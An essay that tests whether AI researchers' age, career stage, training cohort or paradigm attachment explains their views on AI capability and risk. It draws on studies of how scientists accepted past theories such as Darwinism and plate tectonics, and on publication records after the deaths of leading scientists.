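# Career stage, paradigm attachment and AI researchers' views on capability and risk

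## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and how dangerous they are. Many people attribute the disagreement to the researchers' careers. They say older researchers doubt the new methods because these displaced the ones they built their careers on, while younger researchers have seen only success and so expect, or fear, more of it. The general idea comes from the history and sociology of science, where Planck's principle holds that new scientific ideas win because their opponents die and newcomers replace them, with little persuasion. If the principle holds for AI, listeners have a reason to discount some opinions based on who holds them.

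### The explanation in use

Commentators apply the explanation to both sceptics and worriers. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural networks, argued for years that making language models bigger would not produce reasoning or understanding. Ojha's *The Man Who Can't Be Moved* describes how people cast LeCun as the "old guard" for this, and how differently they reacted when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar remark. The difference in reactions may have had little to do with age. Sutskever had helped to build the programme of improving models by making them bigger, so his doubt went against his own interest, and people tend to find such doubt more convincing.

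People who worry about AI risk, by contrast, are dismissed as too young. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned publicly that AI might end humanity. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer aged 70, said of the young people at such companies: "They're 25 years old, they're naive, they don't do engineering work". But Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's neural networks and who is older than Jordan, has the same fear. Asked about Hinton, Jordan no longer cited youth and objected instead that Hinton had never created a company offering real services to real people. Only one of Jordan's objections bears directly on whether Hinton is right, which is that no step in Hinton's argument is credible. That argument goes from copying the brain in silicon, to pooling what all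 the copies learn, to superintelligence.

Some people had dismissed Coxon as an entry-level employee. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who rejects Coxon's forecast, called that description absurd in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), because Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

Some researchers apply the explanation to themselves. In 2017 Hinton told Axios that he had become suspicious of backpropagation, the training method he had helped to make famous. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* quotes the remark that followed: "Max Planck said, 'Science progresses one funeral at a time.'" Hinton added that the future depended on some graduate student who was "deeply suspicious of everything I have said".

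### Planck, Kuhn and Clarke

In his *Scientific Autobiography*, which appeared in English in 1950, the physicist Max Planck wrote that a new truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents, but because they eventually die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar with it". The phrase "funeral by funeral" came later. O'Toole (2017), in *Adage*, found that the economist Paul Samuelson used it in 1975 and credited Planck. Elsewhere in the autobiography, Planck wrote more cautiously that an innovation "rarely" converts its opponents, and added that the young know the new ideas from the beginning. So Planck described both old opponents dying and young people learning different ideas from the start. The second process could change a field even if nobody died.

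Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, took up Planck's remark in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used "paradigm" to mean the shared methods, examples and assumptions within which a scientific community works. Researchers expect their paradigm to solve the puzzles they work on, and someone who has spent a whole career inside it may never accept a replacement. Kuhn did not regard this resistance as a breach of scientific standards, because the same confidence gives researchers the patience for detailed work. He also expected most scientists to accept the new paradigm eventually, a few at a time. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, in *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*, puts Kuhn's point in terms of self-interest, saying that established scientists have an incentive to resist a theory that would undo their life's work. The two explanations differ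 because a researcher who expects the old approach to recover is making a forecast, perhaps a bad one, while a researcher protecting a reputation isn't responding to the evidence at all.

Mercier thinks Planck was wrong. Joseph Priestley believed until his death in phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, but most chemists accepted Lavoisier's alternative within years of its reaching a workable form. Studies of who accepted Darwin's theory and plate tectonics also found that age explained little. In *Science Advances By Funerals*, the neurobiologist Samuel Barondes (2014) argues that opinion changes quickly, without opponents having to die, when decisive experiments are easy, but that a weak position can survive for generations when they are hard. This condition matters a good deal for AI. Barondes attributes change more to ambitious newcomers than to the deaths of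 opponents.

If enough newcomers join a field, they can change its average opinion even if no existing member dies or changes their mind. Suppose a field has 1,000 members, 20% of whom accept a new idea. If 4,000 more people join and 80% of them accept it, the field's overall share rises to 68%. A change in average opinion caused by a change in membership is called cohort replacement.

The other common form of the explanation is the first law of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, from 1962. Clarke wrote that when a "distinguished but elderly scientist" says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, but "When he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (October 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks admitted that he should probably be wary of that second sentence, because he was more conservative than others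 about the speed of AI. Brooks doubted the timetable but thought that people were probably underestimating AI's long-term prospects, so Clarke's warning about claims of impossibility hardly applies to him.

Unlike Planck's principle, Clarke's law is lopsided. It counts against an eminent old sceptic who says "never" and in favour of an eminent old worrier who says "it could happen". Isaac Asimov later proposed a corollary that if the lay public rallies with great fervour to an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right after all. A person can use these two sayings to defend either side of most arguments about AI, so neither is much use as evidence.

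### Four causes that the explanation runs together

"He's from another generation" can mean at least four things: age, career stage, training cohort or paradigm attachment.

The mechanism specific to age, meaning years since birth, is a shorter time horizon. A researcher with five working years left has little time to benefit from a new method after spending two of them learning it, and may also give less thought to events thirty years away. A shorter horizon explains what people choose to work on better than what they believe, since someone can decide not to retrain and still think the new method will succeed.

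Career stage is how far a researcher has progressed in their career, usually measured by years since starting the PhD, years in the field or number of citations. It often goes with age, but someone who enters the field at 45 is older and still junior. A long career gives a researcher more reputation to lose and more skills that a new method can make worthless, although early-career researchers can also see their skills lose their value. Kyle Roth, writing as a younger researcher in *AI research is dead, long live AI* (2026), describes his own field of natural language processing as "completely hollowed out" by large language models. Junior researchers also have their own incentives. The newcomers Barondes describes are eager to make a mark and gain most when the existing order is overturned.

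A long career also brings knowledge, including knowledge of predictions that failed. Brooks wrote in 2017 that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and, he believed, were doing so again. He still held this view in January 2025, when Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported him as saying that breathless predictions had accompanied AI since the 1950s and that the only new development was their spread to the wider public. Forecasters should give some weight to this record of failure, which misleads only if the present differs from the earlier episodes and the veteran has not noticed. Two senior researchers may therefore express the same doubt for different reasons. If one is protecting a reputation and the other is drawing on experience of the 1980s, a listener should discount the first and perhaps give extra weight to the second. Jordan's complaint about 25-year-olds is also about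 experience, since his main objection is that they have never built products at a large company.

A training cohort is the group of researchers who trained in the same years and so learned the same methods as standard. It shapes their views through habit, because researchers keep the ideas of a good problem or a convincing result that they first learned as students. Training can even affect what they take the word AI to mean. Roth, for example, was surprised to learn that researchers had once counted route-planning algorithms as part of the field.

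Paradigm attachment is a tendency to favour the approach in which one trained or has invested, beyond what the evidence supports. It is hard to measure because an observer needs an independent idea of what the evidence supports. It also has no fixed connection with age. Hinton told Galanos (2024) that he had worked on neural networks ever since starting at Edinburgh in 1972, though for a long time "they didn't work very well". On the podcast *Machine Learning*, he recalled that his supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had published on neural networks but switched to the rival approach at about the time Hinton arrived, while Hinton himself stayed with them for decades. An observer in the 1980s or 1990s could easily have diagnosed Hinton with paradigm attachment, but he turned out to be right about the method. LeCun now faces a version of the charge that has nothing to do with his age.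 In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Marcus accuses him of refusing to discuss what the older, rule-based tradition offers.

### Symbolic AI, connectionism and a researcher who started in 1985

The rivalry in those examples is between symbolic AI and connectionism. Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols, rules and logic. Its best-known commercial products were expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. Connectionism builds intelligence from networks of simple units and learns the strengths of their connections from examples. It led to deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. These networks usually learn through backpropagation. According to a University of Houston explainer, this procedure compares the network's output with the correct answer, traces the error backwards through the network, and adjusts each connection to reduce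 the error, repeating these steps thousands of times. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known.

Suppose a researcher born in 1961 began a PhD in 1985 and in 2023 doubts that large language models will lead to general intelligence. The researcher is 62, which fits the age explanation. In 1985 symbolic methods were standard and the backpropagation paper would not appear until the following year, which fits both training cohort and paradigm attachment. The researcher also remembers the inflated hopes of the 1980s, which fits experience. The case fits all these explanations equally well, and it fits just as well if the researcher examined the models and judged them inadequate.

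Jerry Kaplan is a real person with much the same profile. He received his PhD in 1979 and co-founded Teknowledge, one of the first companies to sell expert systems. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he called the fear that AI will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". Kaplan went on to found companies in tablet computing and online auctions, so it is doubtful how much of his standing depends on symbolic AI. This makes it harder to explain his view as a defence of his early work on expert systems.

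To separate these causes, we have to compare the researcher with other people. A 62-year-old who moved into AI from another field in 2015 is the same age as our researcher but lacks the training and the memories. Someone who began in 1985 but chose neural networks shares the researcher's age and memories but works in a different paradigm. The researcher's own opinions from 1995, if anyone recorded them, would show whether the doubt came before old age.

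### Why one survey cannot separate age from cohort

Even a large survey cannot separate the effects of age and birth year if it is run only once. Age equals survey year minus birth year, to within a year, and the survey year is the same for everyone, so researchers cannot compare people of different ages who were born in the same year.

Suppose that a person's forecast depends on both in a straight line:

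forecast = a + b × age + c × birth year

In a 2023 survey, birth year is 2023 − age. Substituting gives:

forecast = (a + 2023c) + (b − c) × age

The data determine only the difference b − c. If each extra year of age goes with a forecast 0.2 percentage points lower, at least three explanations would produce identical data. Ageing may lower forecasts by 0.2 points a year while birth year has no effect (b = −0.2, c = 0). Ageing may have no effect while each later birth year adds 0.2 points (b = 0, c = 0.2). Or ageing may raise forecasts by 0.3 points a year while each later birth year adds 0.5 points (b = 0.3, c = 0.5).

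The same identity links career stage with training cohort, because years since the PhD began equals survey year minus the year it began. Repeating the survey only partly separates them, because it introduces a period effect, meaning anything that affects everyone at once, such as the release of ChatGPT. Age still equals survey year minus birth year, so an analyst can add any amount to the yearly age and cohort effects, subtract the same amount from the yearly period effect, and fit the data equally well. Statisticians call this the age-period-cohort problem. For straight-line trends, no amount of data can solve it without an assumption from outside the data.

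The cause of a difference in opinion is easier to identify when the change is sudden. If people who began their PhDs in 2011 and those who began in 2013 hold sharply different views, and a survey a decade later finds the same gap between the two groups, ageing is a poor explanation. Surveying the same people repeatedly also helps, since it shows whether individuals change their minds or opinion shifts only because people join and leave the field. Paradigm attachment can be tested by comparing people of the same age and cohort who trained in different approaches.

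### Capability and risk are separate outcomes

The survey could be measuring views on capability, meaning what AI will be able to do and when, or views on risk, meaning how bad the results could be and how likely that is. The main survey milestone for capability is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

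Views on capability and risk can vary independently. Kaplan calls AI very powerful and expects it to improve life and work enormously, but dismisses a takeover. Marcus doubts that current methods lead to trustworthy AI and rejects the idea of extinction by 2030, but still sees many real risks. Hinton left Google at 75, partly because of his age. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he also left because he had changed his mind about digital intelligence. In *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, Fisher and Severini (2025) treat whether artificial general intelligence will transform society as a question that comes before whether the transformation will help or harm. They trace disagreement on the first question largely to people's philosophies of technological change, which may have little to do with career stage.

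Views on capability and risk need to be tested separately because attachment to a paradigm can affect them differently. A researcher attached to symbolic AI should expect less of neural networks. The same researcher could be less worried about risk, because weak systems cannot take over, or more worried, because Marcus's complaint that networks are "opaque, uninterpretable" is also a reason not to trust them. Someone who predicts that "older researchers are more sceptical" without specifying the outcome can count any result on risk as support.

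### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Scepticism about capability rises with age within every training group, and individuals grow more sceptical as they get older | Old and young researchers with the same training agree |
| Career stage, through reputation and skills | Doubt is strongest among people whose own standing rests on displaced methods | Senior people with much to lose change their views as readily as juniors |
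| Career stage, through knowledge | Senior researchers give more cautious forecasts, and these prove more accurate | Senior researchers are more cautious and no more accurate |
| Training cohort | Opinion changes sharply between entry years when standard methods changed, and the gap persists as people age | The gap closes within a few years as individuals revise |
| Paradigm attachment | Researchers of one age and cohort divide by approach, and judge evidence for their own side more leniently | Researchers from rival approaches read the same result the same way |
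| Selection effect | Groups already differ when their members join | Newcomers to each group start out alike and drift apart later |
| Shared evidence | All groups move in the same direction after a striking result | Some groups do not move at all |

Several of these could be true at once. Planck's principle also implies a limit on how fast a field's views can change. If a field of constant size replaces a tenth of its members in a year, turnover alone can change the share holding any view by at most ten percentage points. A larger change in that year means some people changed their minds.

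Barondes's condition suggests that, if training or reputation distorts opinion, groups should differ more on forecasts for distant dates and on risk than on what current systems can do. Both sides can check the result of a test of a current model, but not a forecast for 2060 or an estimate of the chance of human extinction.

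## Studies of who accepted past theories, by age

To test Planck's principle, historians and sociologists pick a completed scientific revolution and list people who were working in the field at the time. They use those people's writings to estimate when each accepted the new theory, then compare those dates with the people's ages. If Planck was right about opponents, older scientists should have accepted the theory late or never.

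### Darwin and the British scientists

Darwin expected age to matter, and in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) he looked to "young and rising naturalists" for a fair hearing. In 1978 the philosopher David Hull, with Tessner and Diamond, tested this expectation in *Planck's Principle*, a paper in *Science*. The research blog Nintil gives their main figures. Of 67 British scientists, 50 had accepted evolution ten years after Darwin's book appeared. Their average age was 39.6, compared with 48.1 for the 17 who had not accepted it. Age explained less than 10% of the variation in who accepted the theory, and among those who did, it did not predict who converted early.

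Wray, in *Reflections on Method in Philosophy of Science*, concludes from this study that Planck's principle is a myth. This is a fair verdict on Planck's claim that opponents do not convert, since three-quarters of the sample converted within a decade. It is less fair to the weaker claim that older scientists are harder to persuade, because age can explain little of the variation even when young and old differ greatly. If the ages in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 years, the 8.5-year gap would explain about 9% of the variation, which fits the published result. A 30-year-old would then have had roughly an 87% chance of accepting evolution within the decade, and a 60-year-old roughly 53%. The 60-year-old would have been more than three times as likely to hold out, but guessing a 60-year-old's opinion from age alone would still have been wrong nearly half the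 time.

The result also depends on what counts as acceptance. As Wray points out, Hull and colleagues tested whether scientists accepted that species evolve, not whether they accepted natural selection as the cause. A scientist who believed in evolution but thought Darwin had the mechanism wrong therefore counted as a convert. Biologists did not generally accept natural selection as the main mechanism until well into the twentieth century, when almost everyone who had been an adult in 1859 was dead. A test of whether scientists accepted natural selection might therefore have given Planck's principle more support.

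According to Fischer's *Max Planck on innovation and age*, a later study of the same episode by Levin, Stephan and Walker (1995) followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution. This strengthens the result for Darwin's theory, but it still covers only one theory in one decade, so it adds little to the case for a general rule.

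Both studies rely on written opinions, and prominent people leave more of those. Hull later warned about this kind of bias in *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science*. He observed that the history of Victorian natural history looks very different when historians include ordinary anatomists in medical schools along with Darwin and other famous names. An anatomist who never wrote about the *Origin* would have left no record of a conversion date.

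A single date can also misdescribe how people change their minds. Hull gives the example of the geneticist T. H. Morgan, whose work on fruit flies led him to abandon nearly every belief he had designed his experiments to support. Morgan gave up these beliefs one at a time and reported no moment of conversion. Hull still thought researchers should put up with crude measures, because they can improve a measure only by using it.

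### Persuasion and replacement

Even a perfect record of ages and conversion dates would answer only part of Planck's question, because it leaves out cohort replacement. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, separate these contributions with an equation from evolutionary biology. Applied to the acceptance of a theory, it reads:

R × Δ = i(N − A) − e(L − A) + r × δ

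Here A is the share of the field that accepts the theory at the start, and Δ is the change in that share. N is the share of newcomers who accept it, and L is the share of leavers who do. As fractions of the original membership, i is the number of newcomers, e the number who leave, and r the number who stay. δ is the change in the accepting share among those who stay, and R is the field's final size divided by its original size.

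In a hypothetical field of 100 scientists, 20 accept a theory. Over ten years, 20 opponents retire and 20 newcomers arrive, 18 of whom accept it. Of the 80 who stay, 40 switch to accepting it. Acceptance rises from 20% to 78%. Newcomers account for 14 of the 58 percentage points, departures for 4 and persuasion for 40. Hull and colleagues followed a fixed set of people, so every conversion they counted was a case of persuasion, and their study did not measure how much the arrival of young Darwinians added.

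Sobchuk and Beheim applied the equation to fiction, using 23,162 works in English by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. Topics changed more through turnover among authors than through authors changing topics during their careers, and the arrival of new authors had almost twice the effect of departures. The result may not carry over to science, where experiments can give researchers a reason to abandon a subject. Sobchuk and Beheim consider the evidence on science mixed, and they think studies conflict partly because some measure only arrivals and others only departures, and partly because newcomers matter more in some periods than in others.

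### Economic historians and cliometrics

Cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history, required new skills, so it should have been harder for older scholars to adopt than evolution was. In *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, Diamond (1980) noted that economic theories of investment in skills seem to predict slower acceptance among older people, who have less time left to benefit from what they learn. Diamond, one of Hull's co-authors, classified 117 people as cliometricians or non-cliometricians and recorded when each was born and received a PhD. Year of birth had a statistically significant effect, but again explained less than 10% of the variation.

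Diamond sorted historians into users and non-users of cliometrics, so the result does not show when anyone adopted it. A historian who retrained at 50 is counted the same way as one who learned it as a student. Like any single survey, the study also cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of training cohort. Non-use does not prove rejection either, because a historian could have thought cliometrics excellent and still left it to younger colleagues.

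Diamond also tried to test Planck's principle on marginal utility, the theory that the value of a good depends on the benefit of one more unit of it. The sample came from an existing list of economists who accepted the theory, all of whom were between 4 and 34 years old when it appeared in 1871. The absence of older economists is limited support for the principle, because the list includes no one who rejected the theory. Diamond considered the test doubtful because the sample was small, the ages were unsuitable and the dates of acceptance were hard to establish. In the same paper, Diamond mentions unpublished work by David Levy on the wage-push theory of inflation that also went against the principle.

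### Plate tectonics and the cost of being early

Geologists had assumed since the middle of the nineteenth century that the Earth's crust does not move sideways, and most rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s, often with hostility. British research on the history of the Earth's magnetic field revived interest in the theory in the 1950s, and in 1966 and 1967 discoveries about the sea floor, magnetism and earthquakes persuaded many geologists that the crust does move sideways. Trefil, a physicist, writes that the scientific community changed its view in less than five years. Too few geologists could have died or retired in that time to explain the change.

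Nitecki and colleagues surveyed geologists about the theory in 1978. Such surveys depend on what people remember, or are willing to admit, about their earlier opinions. Peter Messeri's *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988) used publications instead. Messeri examined the work of 96 North American earth scientists who were doing relevant research in the 1960s and early 1970s, and dated each person's acceptance to the year they began doing research that assumed the crust moves. Messeri also collected information on their training, research interests and careers, to check whether differences by age were due to something else, such as eminence.

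Those who adopted the theory by 1963 were on average 19 years older, in career age, than those who had not, and those who adopted it in 1964 were 23 years older. The gap began to narrow in 1966, when opinion in the field turned in favour of the theory. It later reversed, and later adopters tended to be younger than the holdouts.

Messeri explains this by distinguishing high-risk from low-risk situations. In a high-risk situation, most of the field regards the new theory as heresy or as unworthy of discussion, and supporting it can damage a career. A professor with a permanent post and an established reputation has less to lose than a junior researcher who needs a job, a grant or a favourable reference, so the first supporters should tend to be middle-aged or older. In a low-risk situation, the theory already has a respectable following, and supporting it is unlikely to damage a career. Acceptance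 then depends on how keen people are to take up the theory, and the young are likely to be keener because they have less invested in the old one.

Messeri developed this idea partly from McCann's research on the eighteenth-century revolution in chemistry, when chemists abandoned phlogiston for Lavoisier's theory of oxygen. McCann found that, in papers published between 1760 and 1795, younger authors were more likely to use the new theory. But this difference appeared only after 1785, when most chemists were converting. The first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. McCann also thought that the rising average age of British scientists had slowed acceptance among those of every age. If so, an aging field can make its young members more cautious too, and comparing young and old members within the field would miss this effect.

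Messeri tested the idea on a new case, plate tectonics, which makes the result more convincing than another explanation of the chemistry data would have been. But very few people adopted the theory before 1966, so those averages of 19 and 23 years depend on a handful of individuals. Publications also record only what scientists were willing to say in public. A junior geologist might have been privately convinced in 1964 and waited until 1967 to say so. That would fit Messeri's explanation, but it would mean that seniority affected the courage to act on a belief more than the belief itself.

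Permanent posts may also give less freedom than the explanation assumes. Nintil points out that tenured professors have students and junior staff whose careers depend on publishing work that others will accept. A professor who adopts a disreputable theory risks those careers as well.

Wray found a similar pattern among the people who began the revolutions that Kuhn discusses in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Middle-aged scientists were more likely than any other age group to have made the decisive discovery. Fischer gives their average age as 38. Wray suspects that the reason is productivity, since scientists tend to make their most important contributions in the years when they publish most, which would make Messeri's explanation unnecessary. Whatever the reason, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that young outsiders overthrow fields run by the old.

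If Messeri is right, a study's result depends on when it measures acceptance. Someone who surveyed geologists in 1964 would have concluded that older scientists were more open to new ideas, and someone who surveyed the remaining holdouts a few years later might have concluded the opposite. A study that pooled the whole period could find no effect of age, because the early and late differences would partly cancel. This may be one reason age did not predict the speed of conversion to Darwinism.

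When most AI researchers favour a method, doubting it in public is less risky for a senior researcher than for a junior one, just as supporting continental drift was less risky for a senior geologist in 1963. Seniority can make it safer to hold any unpopular opinion, including a good one.

### Sulloway's 28 controversies

The largest collection of cases comes from the historian Frank Sulloway. His book *Born to Rebel* (1996) argued that later-born children are more likely than firstborns to support radical ideas, and his chapter in the *Handbook of Genius*, summarised by Nintil, gives more detail on age. The chapter covers 28 scientific controversies from 1543 to the 1960s and almost 4,000 scientists. Scientists younger than average were 1.6 times as likely to support an innovation as those older than average. Supporters and opponents differed in age by 14.6 years on average, and the most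 committed people on each side differed by almost twice that. Socially liberal scientists were also more likely to be supporters, while eminence made no difference in most cases.

These differences are much larger than the one Hull and colleagues found, and they are the best evidence for Planck's idea in this literature. But the link between age and support varied widely between controversies. In the dispute over Freud's psychoanalysis, which involved 218 people, the correlation was −0.50, so age explained about a quarter of the variation in support. In the nineteenth-century dispute over spontaneous generation, the idea that living things can arise from lifeless matter, the correlation between age and support for the effort to refute it was +0.09 among 43 people, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group that small. The average across all 28 controversies therefore gives little guidance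 about the next one unless one knows which earlier ones it resembles.

Critics have concentrated on Sulloway's claims about birth order. Freese, Powell and Steelman (1999) looked for the predicted differences in social attitudes among American adults and did not find them. Frederic Townsend tried to reconstruct the research behind the book and disputed its data, and Sulloway answered in *Born to Rebel and Its Critics*. The result for age does not depend on whether firstborns are conservative, and birth dates are easy to check. But Sulloway's classification of people as supporters or opponents is more a matter of judgement, and mistakes in it would weaken the findings on both age and birth order.

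### Theories that lost

Nearly all these studies examine a theory that was eventually accepted. Anyone who resisted it therefore turned out to be wrong, and if older scientists resisted longer, they appear to have had worse judgement. The same caution would have helped them if the theory had turned out to be false.

Studying only the theories that won can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Of 100 new theories, ten are true. Junior scientists accept 60% of the theories and senior scientists accept 30%, whether the theories are true or false. A historian who studies only the ten true theories will find that the juniors were right 60% of the time and the seniors 30%. Over all 100 theories, the juniors were right 42% of the time and the seniors 66%, only because most of the theories were false and the seniors accepted fewer of them. To find out who has better judgement, the historian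 would have to compare how often each group accepts true theories with how often it accepts false ones.

Resisting a theory that later wins acceptance can be reasonable at the time. The theory that geologists accepted in the 1960s differed from the one Wegener had proposed. Trefil notes that Wegener's version contained false claims, such as that the continents would rise over time, and lacked a convincing account of what moved them. The geologists who raised these objections in the 1920s correctly rejected much of his theory, though they were wrong about whether continents move.

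Earth scientists adopted plate tectonics before anyone had demonstrated it, according to *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019), the recollections of a scientist who took part in the change early in their career. A few major observations remained unexplained or seemed to contradict the theory, and supporters set these aside to deal with later. A geologist who held out in 1968 because of those observations may have been attached to the old theory or may have given the observations more weight than the majority did, and the date they accepted the new theory doesn't show which.

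Little research exists on who accepted theories that failed. The clearest case is polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists in the 1960s and turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. According to Nintil, a 1988 study by Diamond found that young scientists were no more likely than older ones to believe in it. This counts against the idea that young scientists will accept anything new, though it is a single case and the episode lasted only a few years.

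Of Sulloway's controversies, psychoanalysis had the strongest support from the young among those Nintil quotes, with a correlation of −0.50. Many of Freud's central claims have since lost their scientific standing, so the older sceptics had the stronger case on those claims. In the dispute over spontaneous generation, the side that Sulloway classes as conservative was right, because microbes do not appear in sterile broth unless something carries them in.

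A larger sample of failed theories could help show whether young scientists accept false theories as eagerly as true ones. If they do, their earlier acceptance of the true ones would reflect a general taste for novelty, and an older person's doubt about a new idea should carry no less weight. If they are quicker only with true theories, that would be a reason to trust the young more. Such a sample would be hard to assemble, because people who supported a failed theory have little reason to keep writing about it and historians have little reason to look for them.

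Studies that cover only theories that were eventually accepted make the scientists who resisted them look more foolish than they were, but the studies may also underestimate how much harm resistance does. If senior scientists ever prevented a true theory from getting the money or attention it needed, and nobody revived it, that theory does not appear on any list of scientific revolutions.

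## Publication records and the deaths of leading scientists

If senior scientists keep good ideas out of a field, more of those ideas should appear after the scientists die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in biomedicine in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied ordinary research within a settled framework rather than revolutions like those over evolution and plate tectonics. Once a revolutionary theory has emerged, they argued, scientists lose a great deal by ignoring it. In everyday research, no single result settles who is right, so a powerful scientist may have more influence over what others do.

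### How the comparison works

Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 elite academic life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Scientists qualified as elite through large grants, many citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while they were still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61, and 41% died suddenly.

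Azoulay and colleagues then defined the subfields in which each star had worked. They took the papers from the last five years of the star's life on which the star was the last author, which in biomedicine usually means the head of the laboratory. For each paper, they found related papers using an algorithm from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The algorithm compares words in titles and abstracts, along with subject keywords assigned by professional indexers. Each of the star's papers, together with its related papers, counted as one subfield. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in that period and so had 12 subfields. One of those papers, on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related papers. The algorithm ignores citations and collaborations, so a subfield can include people who had nothing to do with the star. The 452 scientists had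 3,076 subfields in total.

A subfield may grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to anyone's death, so each one needed a comparison. Azoulay and colleagues looked for papers from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations and whose last author was a living star of similar age. One match for Herskowitz's yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. They assigned each of the resulting 31,142 control subfields the date of death of the deceased star it was matched to.

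They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. In simplified form, their model is:

expected papers per year = exp(β₁ × after + β₂ × after × died + controls)

"After" equals 1 in the years following the death and 0 before it. "Died" equals 1 for subfields that lost their star and 0 for the control subfields. The model controls for calendar year, subfield age and permanent differences between subfields. β₂ therefore captures the extra change in subfields where a star died, and 100 × (e^β₂ − 1) converts it to a percentage.

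Suppose two matched subfields each published ten papers a year before a star scientist in one of them died. Afterwards, the control subfield publishes 7 a year and the other publishes 7.6. Both have shrunk, but the subfield that lost its star has 8.6% more papers than the control. In the real subfields, activity peaked about two years before the death in both groups and then declined, so the study's reported increases are relative to a falling baseline.

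### What changed after the deaths

After a star's death, former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield. Scientists who had never written a paper with the star published 8.6% more, the same figure as in the 2015 working paper. The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths, and the differences grew afterwards. After five years, the additional papers from non-collaborators had made up for the drop in collaborators' papers.

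The extra papers were unusually influential. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers among the most-cited 1% of their year, and no more in the bottom quarter. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research, mostly from outside the subfield.

Most of the extra papers came from people who had not been active in the subfield before. These newcomers were mostly established scientists from neighbouring areas, whereas Planck expected a new generation to grow up with the new idea. Only about 1% of the papers in these biomedical subfields came from authors publishing for the first time, although the data miss trainees who never got a faculty job. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so they must have done less work elsewhere.

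The stars' ages at death also fit Planck's account poorly. Most of the effect came from stars who died younger, and the effect for older stars was small and uncertain. If scientists grew more obstructive with age, the deaths of the oldest should have made the most difference. Perhaps outsiders had already stopped treating the oldest stars as rivals.

### Deterrence and gatekeeping

The overall result cannot be due to stars keeping outsiders away by turning down their grant applications and papers. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on a funding panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the five years before they died, and only three others had edited a journal.

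Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders chose to stay away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. The effect was concentrated among the most eminent stars. Non-collaborators published about 18% more after the death of a star with above-median NIH funding, but only about 1% more after the death of a star with below-median funding. An outsider could reasonably avoid competing with an eminent star without expecting any hostility, because the best laboratory in the world will probably be the first to solve a problem it is working on.

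Collaborators who outlived the star may also have acted as gatekeepers. After the more eminent stars died, non-collaborators published about 14% more if relatively few of the star's co-authors had served on NIH panels, but there was no detectable increase if many had. Entry was also weaker in subfields where researchers shared a narrow set of questions and methods, or mostly wrote papers with one another. These results are less secure than the main one because, although the deaths came at more or less arbitrary times, powerful co-authors are not distributed at random, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, a 2025 paper on the rise of deep learning, likewise attributes resistance to the position and influence of incumbents more than to age alone.

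None of this shows that the stars were wrong about anything. Azoulay and colleagues did not measure anyone's opinions, and they point out that the newcomers' results did not necessarily contradict what the subfield already accepted. A star and a newcomer could have agreed on every established fact and disagreed only about which experiment to do next. The newcomers' high citation counts show that other scientists found their papers useful, but the papers could have been useful even if the star had been right about everything.

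In their 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds* quotes Azoulay as saying, "The conclusion of this paper is not that stars are bad". In the more cautious published version, Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that control by a few leaders may help a young field build on shared methods, and they draw no policy conclusions.

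The result may not apply to AI. Azoulay and colleagues expected insiders to take over more often in fields where research needs expensive equipment, and they left open whether the pattern holds in industry. Much leading AI research needs very expensive computing and happens inside companies.

### Who tries out new ideas

Studies of deaths cover a few hundred eminent scientists and the people around them. To study ordinary scientists, researchers have analyzed the text and references of millions of papers.

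In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2019), Packalen and Bhattacharya analysed 20 million biomedical articles. They searched titles and abstracts for commonly used phrases of one to three words and dated each phrase by its first appearance (Physics Today, *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas*, 2015). They counted a paper as trying out a new idea if it used a phrase soon after the phrase first appeared. Scientists were more likely to try out new ideas in the first 10 to 15 years of their careers than later.

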